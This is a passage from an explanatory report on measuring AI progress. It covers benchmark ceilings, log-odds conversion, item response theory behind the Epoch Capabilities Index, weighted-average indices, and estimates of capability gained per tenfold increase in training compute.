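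### Why rising scores do not prove constant returns

The published score histories for Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 are organized by date, not by training compute. If the log-odds rose by 3 over some period, the gain per order of magnitude of compute was 3 if compute grew tenfold, but 1.5 if it grew a hundredfold. Testing whether returns were constant would require at least two periods with known compute growth, and developers have not published training compute for most leading models.

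Some of the gains on puzzle benchmarks also came from how people ran the models. Poetiq reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's solver has the model write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, fixes errors and combines several independent attempts. A critic objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was meant for general use. Either way, the improvement over Gemini 3 Pro alone required no new training run for that model.

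Spending on each answer also affects scores. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task, while the winner of that year's open competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Part of the gap in scores may come from the elevenfold difference in price.

ARC-AGI-3, in which models play unfamiliar games, provides an even clearer case. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with software that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed its history when it grew long. The score tripled with no change in training compute. On a chart of scores against training compute, one result would lie directly above the other, and a line through the higher one would suggest much better returns than a line through the lower one.

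### Hooker's case against scale

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who has led research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that larger models are no longer reliably better. Her main examples include Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and found that such results were part of a systematic trend.

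Hooker attributes much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as training on examples of instructions and good responses, having small models learn from larger ones, and prompting models to reason step by step. Her examples support this claim well, but they are weaker evidence about returns to compute, because small new models can overtake large old ones even when those returns are constant.

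Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability. A model with a twentieth of the compute of a larger one would be 13 points behind if both used the same training recipe. If the small model instead used a newer recipe that adds 15 points at every scale, it would be 2 points ahead, yet a tenfold increase in compute would still add 10. In the formula capability = a + b × log₁₀(compute), the better recipe raised a and left b unchanged. Detecting a fall in b requires comparing large and small models trained with similar methods.

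A model's parameter count also differs from its training compute, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) uses about as much compute as one with 120 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. Comparing the two by size would wrongly suggest that the smaller one took far less compute to train.

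Hooker's objection to scaling laws is a more serious problem for the ceiling argument. She argues that these laws reliably predict only a model's error in predicting text during pre-training, and that many abilities improve irregularly with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho support this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalysed existing data and found that performance on practical tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern. So a score on one benchmark may be flat because the ability it tests does not improve smoothly with compute, rather than because models have reached the benchmark's ceiling or progress has slowed in general.

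This is compatible with a steady rise in whatever the benchmarks have in common. Zhang and colleagues found that three separate underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in their models' results, but only the largest rose clearly with compute. More compute seems to raise general ability, while strengths and weaknesses specific to one kind of test seem to depend on other things. This is a reason to trust an average over many tests more than the curve for any single test.

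By 2026, Hooker was making stronger claims. "Scaling laws are broken now," she told The Indian Express in *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models* (2026), she called the transformer design "saturated" and said leading companies no longer get triple or quadruple performance gains from more compute. It is unclear what unit she had in mind, but a benchmark score above 33.3% cannot triple, however much the model improves.

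Hooker also predicted that no leading laboratory would quadruple the size of its model over the following year, according to Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026). She has a commercial interest in being right, since her company, Adaption Labs, raised the $50 million to build systems that learn efficiently instead of growing larger. But her prediction is compatible with the jump on FrontierMath Tier 4. If models did not grow much and scores still rose sharply, better methods must have produced most of the gain, as she would expect.

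*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, finds "little hard evidence" that scaling will stop working soon. That fairly describes the public record, but outsiders rarely know how much compute went into the newest models, so the gain from each tenfold increase in compute could fall for some time before they noticed.

### Knowledge tests and reasoning tests

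Zhang and colleagues took up Hooker's argument and asked whether benchmarks saturate simply because people build larger models. They compared two Open LLM Leaderboard tests, MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, and MATH Level 5, which tests mathematical reasoning. For each test, they estimated how well the best 13-billion-parameter models did at the start and end of the period their data covered.

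On MATH Level 5, the estimate for these small models rose from 3% to 94%. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Hooker's description fits the mathematics test much better than the knowledge test. A plausible reason is that small models can learn a method of reasoning and apply it to many problems, but have limited room to store facts.

Their fitted figures also show how a ceiling can shrink the apparent effect of size. In log-odds, the late-period effect for each unit of log parameter count was larger on the mathematics test (0.76) than on the knowledge test (0.47). But the mathematics effect adds only about 3 percentage points to a score of 94%, while the smaller knowledge effect adds about 11 to a score of 52%. Measured in percentage points, size therefore seems hardly to matter for mathematics any more. The log-odds figure for mathematics depends on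 the few problems that small models still get wrong, so it is weak evidence that size matters more there than for knowledge. Still, a small percentage-point lead near the ceiling does not prove that size has stopped helping.

The study also contains flat scores that a ceiling can't explain. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the boundary for a given amount of compute stayed roughly the same from one period to the next between mid-2024 and March 2025. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary was 42% on GPQA and 56% on MMLU-Pro, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Among these openly available models, better methods were not raising the best scores much at fixed compute, so developers needed more compute to get higher scores.

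Zhang and colleagues call a boundary stable if the share of new models above it is within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%, so as many as 4% could exceed it. Their GPQA result is in some tension with Denain's finding that newer models outperformed older ones at equal compute. Denain used the Diamond subset and included DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, which may explain some of the difference. On MATH Level 5, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary kept advancing, mainly for models with the most compute.

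### How to check a flattening curve

Converting scores to log-odds removes the flattening that a logistic curve produces, but only if the analyst has the right ceiling. On a test where guessing earns a score g and the highest attainable score is c, the conversion becomes

ln((s − g)/(c − s)).

Suppose that three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 80%, 84% and 86% on a test where guessing adds nothing to the score. If the ceiling is 100%, the gains in log-odds are 0.27 and 0.16, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. If faulty questions lower the ceiling to 88%, the gains are 0.74 and 0.72, which is nearly constant. Statistical analysis of the three scores can't show which ceiling is correct, so someone has to examine the questions that the models get wrong.

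Even that will not produce a clear ceiling for some tests. Majumdar found that top scores on two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, were tightly bunched well below 100%, which he attributes to ambiguity in the questions. When the right answer depends on what the asker meant, readers may disagree about whether the best models have reached the limit.

A harder test from the same period is often more informative than a conversion. In November 2026, the ARC Prize leaderboard listed Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% and GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI, which made them look almost equal. On ARC-AGI-2 they scored 81.7% and 95.8%, and on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 2.55% and 100%. The last gap probably overstates the difference between the trained models, because the software around a model strongly affects its ARC-AGI-3 score. But the ARC-AGI-2 result alone shows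 that a two-point gap near the top can hide a large difference. If the two models had also tied on the harder tests, well below the ceiling, a real plateau would have been the better explanation.

Measuring what compute contributes requires several models of known training compute, trained by the same recipe and tested with the same settings and the same budget for each answer. At least three are needed to see whether the gains are shrinking, because two models give only one gain. The models should also score in the middle of the test's range, where a real difference in capability visibly changes the score. Few benchmarks keep three generations of leading models in that range, since each tenfold increase in compute may come with new methods that raise the next model's score to the top of the scale.

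## How many benchmarks are joined into one scale

Several benchmarks of increasing difficulty could together cover a wider range of models than any one of them. But their scores are not directly comparable, because 60% on a hard test may be a better result than 90% on an easy one. Schools and examination boards had this problem long before AI developers did, and stitched indices of AI capability borrow their solution, item response theory (IRT).

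### Item response theory in schools

Suppose two classes sit different mathematics exams, and one class averages 70% and the other 60%. The first class may be better at mathematics, or its exam may have been easier. If the two exams have ten questions in common, the results on those ten can show which. If both classes do equally well on them, the pupils are probably about equally able, and the ten-point gap comes from the other questions.

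IRT turns this reasoning into a statistical model. It gives each pupil an ability and each question (or "item") a difficulty, both on the same scale. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, write the common two-parameter version as

chance of a right answer = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where "logistic" is the S-curve described earlier. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope, which psychologists call discrimination, sets how sharply the question separates pupils just above its difficulty from pupils just below. With a slope of 2, a pupil one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a pupil one unit below it 12% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%.

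Statisticians can't observe the abilities or the difficulties directly, so they look for the values that best explain which pupils got which questions right. The two kinds of estimate depend on each other, because a question is rated as hard if able pupils miss it, and pupils are rated as able if they get hard questions right. Statisticians can still solve for all the values together, as with simultaneous equations, provided that enough pupils have answered overlapping sets of questions.

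### From pupils to AI models

In the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues put AI models in the place of pupils and whole benchmarks in the place of questions:

score(m, b) = logistic(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

This is the curve from the previous section, now with one set of unknowns for every model m and every benchmark b.

C_m is the capability of model m, a single number that has to account for the model's scores in mathematics, programming and everything else. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really describe a model's abilities, and say they chose it to see how well the simplest version would work.

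The fit estimates D_b, the difficulty of benchmark b, so no expert has to judge whether a physics test is harder than a programming test.

α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model needs to gain 2.77/α_b units of capability to go from a score of 20% to one of 80%. For the two benchmarks of equal difficulty compared earlier, Epoch AI gives this distance as about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

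### Three models and two tests

Two tests can be linked through a model that takes both. For example, developers might release models A, B and C in that order, with A taking only an easy test, C taking only a hard one, and B taking both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability if the hard test's slope is 1 | Capability if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | | 0 | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
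| C | | 73% | 5 | 3.5 |

Let the easy test have difficulty 0 and slope 1, which only sets the scale's zero point and unit. A scores 50%, so its capability is 0. B scores 88%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 2, so its capability is about 2.

B also took the hard test and scored 12%, which is log-odds of −2. If that test also has a slope of 1, B, at 2 on the scale, is 2 units below the test's difficulty, which is therefore 4. C scored 73%, which is log-odds of 1, so C is 1 unit above the difficulty, at 5. The step from B to C is 3 units and the step before it was 2, so progress has accelerated.

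The easy test alone would have given the opposite impression. At a capability of 5, C would be expected to score 99% on it, so the gains would have been 38 percentage points from A to B and 11 from B to C.

Now suppose the hard test has a slope of 2. Each unit of capability then changes the log-odds on it by 2, so B is only one unit below the test's difficulty. That puts the difficulty at 3 and C, which is half a unit above it, at 3.5. The steps become 2 and 1.5 units, so the same four scores now indicate a slowdown.

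We can't tell from those four scores which slope is correct, because there are five unknowns: three capabilities, and the hard test's difficulty and slope. We could find out by giving both tests to a fourth model. If that model scores 95% on the easy test, its capability is about 3. It should then score 27% on the hard test if the slope is 1, and 50% if the slope is 2.

Even this link is fragile. Suppose the fourth model scores 27% on the hard test and the easy test has 100 questions. One more right answer on the easy test, 96 instead of 95, would lower the hard test's estimated slope from 1.05 to 0.84 and increase the step from B to C from 2.9 units to 3.5. A reliable scale needs many models that have taken both tests, preferably with scores well away from the top and bottom.

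Epoch AI's data contain many such links. For example, its *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on OTIS Mock AIME's competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath. These scores are evidence of how much harder FrontierMath is, and results from every other model tested on both add to that evidence.

### The Rosetta Stone fit

Ho and colleagues applied the model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 cells, so fewer than a fifth were filled. They had to estimate 253 numbers, or about one for every five scores. To keep the links strong, they left out any AI model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

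Epoch AI ran some of the evaluations itself, under consistent conditions. The others came from outside sources, which may have used different prompts or software for different models. If a model had several results on a benchmark under different settings, the fit used the highest.

A computer fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, adjusting them to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The gaps are in percentage points, not log-odds, so one lucky answer near 100% has little effect. On tests with equal slopes, a score of 50% constrains a model's capability about 160 times as strongly as a score of 98%.

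Ho and colleagues also used regularisation, a small penalty on large parameter values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the penalty from the earlier version of the index as

0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all squared capabilities, difficulties and slopes),

where M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the factor in front is about 0.0004. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 would then add about 0.003 to the total, roughly as much as missing one score by 5 percentage points. The penalty hardly matters for a model or benchmark with plenty of informative scores. It does matter for a benchmark on which every model scores zero, because without it the fit would keep improving as the estimated difficulty grew towards infinity.

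### Two choices the data cannot make

Two features of the scale are arbitrary, which statisticians call identifiability problems. The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. In the three-model example, capabilities of 100, 102 and 105 with difficulties of 100 and 104 would fit as well as the original values.

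The size of the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The three models would then be at 0, 4 and 10.

Ho and colleagues removed both freedoms by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande is a 2019 test in which models work out what a pronoun refers to. This choice defines the paper's raw capability unit, in which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Anchoring the scale to other benchmarks instead usually changed the estimates very little.

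The size of a step in raw units therefore means nothing on its own, but the ratio of two steps does not depend on the anchor. In the example with equal slopes, the second step is one and a half times the first whether the models are at 0, 2 and 5 or at 0, 4 and 10. A study of diminishing returns can rely on these ratios alone if the units are equal along the whole scale, but the choice of anchor cannot guarantee that.

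### How well the model fits

The fit accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores overall, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. On individual benchmarks, it accounts on average for 71% of the variation where there are more than 25 scores and 81% where there are more than 40. An error of 10 points is large for predicting one result, but a model in the data has about seven scores, so some of the errors cancel out.

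Other errors seem to vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different skills, a difference that a single capability number cannot represent.

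A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the logistic curve, accounting for 87% of the variation. The good fit is therefore evidence that one number per model captures much of what the benchmarks measure, but it does not show that the logistic curve spaces models correctly along the scale.

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. If every model scores around 3% on a new test, the log-odds are about −3.5. With a slope of 1, the test's difficulty is 3.5 units above the models' capability, and with a slope of 0.5 it is 7 units above. We can't tell which slope is right until models score higher. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

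Faulty questions cause a related problem, because the equation sets every test's ceiling at 100%. On a test with difficulty 0, slope 1 and a true ceiling of 88%, a model with a capability of 5 would score about 87%, but the equation converts that score to a capability of about 1.9. Scores on harder tests can raise the estimate, and the fit may also compensate by giving the faulty test a higher difficulty or a lower slope. Either way, some of the test's errors still affect the scale.

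### Neither date nor compute enters the fit

The fit does not use release dates or training compute. Swapping the release dates of GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the dataset, or multiplying a model's recorded compute by ten, would not change any model's estimated capability.

The Rosetta Stone index is useful for studying returns to scale because, unlike Ruan and colleagues' equivalent-compute estimates, its capability estimates do not assume constant returns. If they formed a straight line against log compute, that would be evidence of constant returns. Ho and colleagues estimate the compute slope, the gain in capability per unit of log compute, in a separate calculation after the fit.

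Release dates can still affect the scale indirectly. Developers usually run the benchmarks that are popular when a model comes out, so models released years apart share few of them. The scale connects these models through a chain of intermediate models and benchmarks, and an error in one link can shift everything beyond it.

At least one index of this kind does use release dates. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits four abilities per model instead of one. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and repeated runs gave different answers. To help the runs agree, the Lab added an expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last, and by more if the interval between releases is longer. The data can overrule that expectation, but because it pushes the estimates towards a steady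 trend, finding such a trend in the results is weaker evidence of steady progress.

### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI began as a rescaled version of this work. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI has kept the same equation but now estimates its parameters differently. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, the staff page of the statistician who leads the work, dates the report on the new method to 4 November 2026. It gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

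The new method is Bayesian. It starts with a broad range of possible values, called a prior, and uses the scores to work out which are plausible. It produces a large collection of complete solutions, called draws, rather than a single best one. Each draw contains a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark.

Epoch AI uses broad priors for capability and difficulty, giving equal probability to all values from −50 to 50 raw units. The method estimates from the data how much slopes typically vary between benchmarks, which discourages extreme slopes for benchmarks with few scores. The difficulties of all the benchmarks must add up to zero and their slopes must have a geometric mean of 1, so no single benchmark sets the zero point or the unit, as WinoGrande previously did.

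### The beta distribution

A Bayesian fit also needs a description of how far actual scores scatter around the predicted ones. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. For a predicted score μ, the standard deviation is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ_b is the noise level of benchmark b, which the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. The beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes scores below 0.1% to 0.1% and scores above 99.9% to 99.9%.

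The method assumes less noise in scores near 0% and 100%, so those scores have more influence than they did under least squares. With σ_b at 0.1 and equal slopes, a score of 50% constrains the capability estimate about 5 times as strongly as a score of 98%, down from 160 times before. This makes better use of small differences between strong models if the differences are real, but it should also make the new index more sensitive to faulty questions on nearly saturated tests.

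### Which models qualify

A model enters the index only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so it must have been tested at a suitable level of difficulty. Epoch AI then uses all the model's scores, including those outside that range. An earlier version of the rule, still found in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, required four benchmark results of any size. A model with 99% on four old tests would have met that requirement, even though such scores show little more than that the model is well above the level of those tests.

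The data include results that developers report for their own models, and developers may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

### Anchors and credible intervals

Epoch AI converts each draw to ECI points by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150:

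ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

In the 2025 paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 raw units and GPT-5 at 2.65. The difference of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one of the paper's raw units equals roughly 24 ECI points. This conversion does not apply to the Bayesian fit, which has its own raw scale.

The published value for each model is its average over all the draws. Epoch AI also gives a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed to set the scale, although Epoch AI is no more certain of their abilities than of any other model's. The other models' intervals describe their position relative to these two.

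The draws also allow a direct comparison of two models. If one model has the higher capability in 97% of the draws, then under the fit there is a 97% probability that it is more capable. Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap is a cruder test, because a change in a benchmark's slope may move both models together, which the separate intervals don't show.

### Why a model's score can change after release

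A model's ECI can change even if nobody retests the model, because Epoch AI refits all models and benchmarks together when it adds data. In the three-model example, C is at 5 if the hard test has a slope of 1. If results from a new model then show that the slope is 2, C drops to 3.5, although its score on the hard test is still 73%.

A change in an anchor model's raw score shifts the other models' ECI scores. In the 2025 paper, o3 scored 2.51 raw units, which converts to 146.7 ECI points. If new results raised GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.75 raw units and left the other models' raw scores unchanged, o3 would fall to 144.9 ECI points. Epoch AI says that such shifts may be slight, but anyone comparing ECI scores should take them from the same edition of the index.

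### Treating a whole benchmark as one question

School examiners apply IRT to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks. Each model therefore has a single score for MMLU, a broad knowledge test of about 16,000 questions. They chose this approach because only average scores are available for many benchmarks. Using those averages let them cover more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier studies that applied IRT to AI models.

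A benchmark's influence therefore depends on how many separate scores its makers publish. If they split it into two halves and published both scores, the fit would give its questions about twice the weight, even though there would be no new answers from any model. In a least-squares fit, an MMLU score also counts as much as a score on a 50-question test, even though chance affects the shorter test far more. The Bayesian ECI can correct for some of this by estimating a separate noise level for each benchmark.

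The average also doesn't show which questions a model got right. One model may solve the easy half of a test and fail the hard half, while another solves many hard questions but makes careless mistakes on easy ones. If both score 50%, the fit counts them as equal on that test. An analyst with answers to individual questions could tell the two models apart, and could also screen for faulty questions, as Hu and colleagues did.

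Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) built *metabench* from the answers of more than 5,000 models to 28,632 questions from six benchmarks. They discarded questions that nearly every model got right and those where success was unrelated to the total score. They then thinned out the rest at random, fitted an IRT model to each benchmark, and kept the questions that were most informative about ability.

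The final selection had 858 questions, just under 3% of the original number. Kipnis and colleagues could reconstruct a model's score on each full benchmark from its answers to these questions, with an average error of 1.24 percentage points. Most benchmark questions therefore add little information beyond what a few well-chosen ones provide. The abilities measured by the six benchmarks also had one common factor, which had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the total score. This supports using a single capability number, but less strongly than a sample of 5,000 models suggests, because most models on the source leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models.

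Krumdick and colleagues avoided that problem by testing 65 models from 26 organisations on the same 109,564 questions, which came from 163 tasks. They fitted IRT models to 55 of the 65 and used the other ten to test the predictions, repeating this with 20 random divisions. For each test model, a program chose 16 questions one at a time, based on the model's earlier answers. The program could then use those 16 answers to predict the model's average scores on 112 tasks the program had not used, with a mean error of less than 7 percentage points.

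The version with several abilities per model, including a general one that affects every question, made the best predictions, ahead of the version with a single ability. A general capability number is therefore informative but leaves out differences that help predict performance on other tasks. The main analysis excluded models trained to reason at length, so it is less certain how well the result applies to the newest systems.

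Question-level answers are expensive to collect and do not exist for many older results. An index built only from them would be more precise but would cover fewer benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had good reason to prefer wide coverage because they were studying returns over many orders of magnitude of compute, but this choice makes the slopes of their benchmarks harder to verify.

### A weighted average as the alternative

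A simpler way to combine benchmarks is to average the scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes the best-known index of this type in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 averages results from nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Each category counts for 25% of the index, and each evaluation counts for 5% to 15%.

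Eight of the nine evaluations give scores that go directly into the average. The ninth, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, based partly on comparisons between pairs of models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model rated 1,000 gets 0.25, and since AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, that adds 3.75 points to the model's index value. The company freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model, so models added later cannot change that model's index value.

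An average is easy to understand and needs no assumptions about S-curves. But people choose the weights, and the index has a maximum of 100, so it flattens as its tests saturate. In the three-model example, suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and every model takes both. The averages for A, B and C are then 26%, 50% and 86%. Another step of 3 units, as large as the one from B to C, would raise the average by only 13 points, to 99%.

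Replacing the easy test restores room for improvement but changes every model's average. If the new test has a difficulty of 8, C scores 5% on it and its average falls from 86% to 39%. A stitched index would assign the new test a higher difficulty and keep C's capability near 5, as long as enough models had taken both the old and new tests.

Artificial Analysis has had to replace tests in its index several times. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 dropped three widely used tests that the best models had largely mastered. It also reports that GPT-5.2 then led with a score of 51. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on version 4.1. Artificial Analysis made the coding tasks harder in version 4.3, partly to reduce saturation.

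GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 53 on version 4.3. The score fell because the index changed. A chart that combined 51 for GPT-5.2, 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra would appear to show progress followed by decline, even though each score is on a different scale.

Within a single version, the average has an advantage over the ECI because Artificial Analysis runs every model under standardised conditions rather than combining results from many sources. But comparing models several years apart would require running the old models on the new tests, where many would probably score too close to zero for anyone to distinguish them by the average.

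## What the index gains for each tenfold of training compute

The ECI puts several generations of models on one scale, so researchers can compare a model's score with its training compute. The comparison is cleanest within a model family, where one developer has used the same recipe at several sizes and the models differ in little besides compute.

Ho and colleagues write the relationship as

C = k × ln F + b,

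where C is capability in raw units, F is training compute in FLOP and b stands for the quality of the recipe, meaning the algorithms and data. The compute slope k is the gain in capability for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Subtracting the equation for one model from the equation for another gives

C₂ − C₁ = k × ln(F₂/F₁) + (b₂ − b₁).

Two models from one family have the same b, so the last term disappears and k is the gain in capability divided by the logarithm of the compute ratio. For models from different families, the unknown difference in b stays in the sum. In an extreme case mentioned by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, but scored slightly higher, at 2.65 raw units against 2.51. Someone who assumed that the two shared a recipe would calculate a slope of −0.09 and conclude that more compute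 makes models worse.

### From k to ECI points

Ho and colleagues had enough data for three model families, all from Meta, with four models in each. They left out distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's outputs, because their own training compute understates the compute that went into them. Including distilled models let them add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

A tenfold increase in compute adds ln 10, or 2.303, to ln F, so it adds 2.303 × k raw units of capability. The two anchor models are 0.84 raw units, or 20 ECI points, apart, so one raw unit equals about 23.8 points.

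| Family | k | Raw units per tenfold | ECI points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 6.6 |
| Mean of the three | 0.168 | 0.39 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 8.2 |

So each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 9 ECI points if the training recipe stays the same. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has refitted the index since 2025, and a later fit may space the models slightly differently.

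The uncertainty in k matters more. Treating the three Meta slopes as a random sample gives their mean a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.27, or 3.5 to 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute. Three families from one company are hardly a random sample, so that range may be too narrow.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 raw units apart, and the compute needed to close that gap depends heavily on the slope k. Compute alone would have to grow about 500-fold with the mean slope, 190-fold with the Llama 2 slope, and about 6,300-fold with the Llama 3.1 slope.

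Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low figure for Llama 3.1 and don't know what caused it. As far as they know, Meta did not distil the smaller models in that family. They kept the figure in the average because they had no strong reason to drop it. That seems right, because Llama 3.1 is the newest of the three families and includes the largest model, so one would expect a low slope there if returns were diminishing.

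### Do the gains shrink with size?

Using a single k for each family assumes that capability rises linearly with log compute, and Ho and colleagues say this assumption might be wrong. One way to check it is to look at each step between model sizes separately.

A table that Epoch AI compiled from the index in September 2026 lists several families by size. It doesn't give training compute, but Ruan and colleagues use a standard rule for estimating it:

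F ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

They put Llama 2-7B, for example, at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which corresponds to 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. If a developer trains every size of model on the same amount of text, compute is proportional to size, so Llama 3.1-70B took 8.75 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-8B, or 0.94 orders of magnitude more. Its lead of 10.1 points is then 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

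| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Compute relative to row above | Gain in points | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 115.4 | 104.2–121.4 | | | |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 | 8.8 times | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 | 5.8 times | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 87.3 | 63.1–99.4 | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 102.4 | 88.1–110.7 | 3 times | 15.1 | 31.6 |
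| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 107.2 | 94.2–115.1 | 2 times | 4.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 112.7 | 102.3–119.1 | 2.3 times | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 116.1 | 106.5–121.6 | 2 times | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 119.2 | 109.6–124.3 | 2.3 times | 3.1 | 8.7 |

In both families, each step up in model size raises the index less per tenfold of compute than the step before. Unequal amounts of training text could distort the figures, but probably not by enough to explain the fall in Llama 3.1. Its two steps would show equal gains per tenfold only if the 405B model had used just 2.1 times the compute of the 70B model, and so little more than a third as much text.

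Other families in the table follow the pattern less consistently. DeepSeek Coder fits it, gaining 36 points per tenfold increase in training compute between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and 10 between 6.7 and 33 billion. StarCoder 2 does the opposite, gaining 13 points per tenfold from 3 to 7 billion parameters and 35 from 7 to 15 billion. Llama 2-34B scores 104.6, a point below Llama 2-13B.

The table also provides a rough check on the conversion from raw units. A straight line through the four Llama 2 models rises by 12.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, compared with 11.0 when converted from the 2025 paper. For Llama 3.1, the figures are 8.1 and 6.6. The September edition gives somewhat steeper slopes, but Llama 3.1's slope is well below Llama 2's in both.

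### How much of the bend could be noise

The intervals in the table are wide. The gain per tenfold of compute falls from 10.8 to 4.6 points, but if the errors in the three Llama 3.1 scores are independent and roughly normal, that 6.2-point fall has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance.

Meta released two almost identical model families in 2024, Llama 3 in April and Llama 3.1 in July, and both include models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Between those sizes, Llama 3 gained 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and Llama 3.1 gained 10.8. If the true figure is nearer to 6.6, much of the bend disappears.

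The Qwen2.5-Coder family is harder to dismiss in this way. Its intervals are even wider, but the five steps get smaller each time, and five numbers in random order would do that only 1 time in 120. Independent errors of several points in each score would more likely have produced a zigzag like the one in Llama 2. But the errors are probably not independent. If the models took largely the same tests, a mistake in the estimated difficulty or slope of one test would shift all their scores in a related way, which could produce a smooth curve as easily as real diminishing returns could.

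### Weak scores for small models

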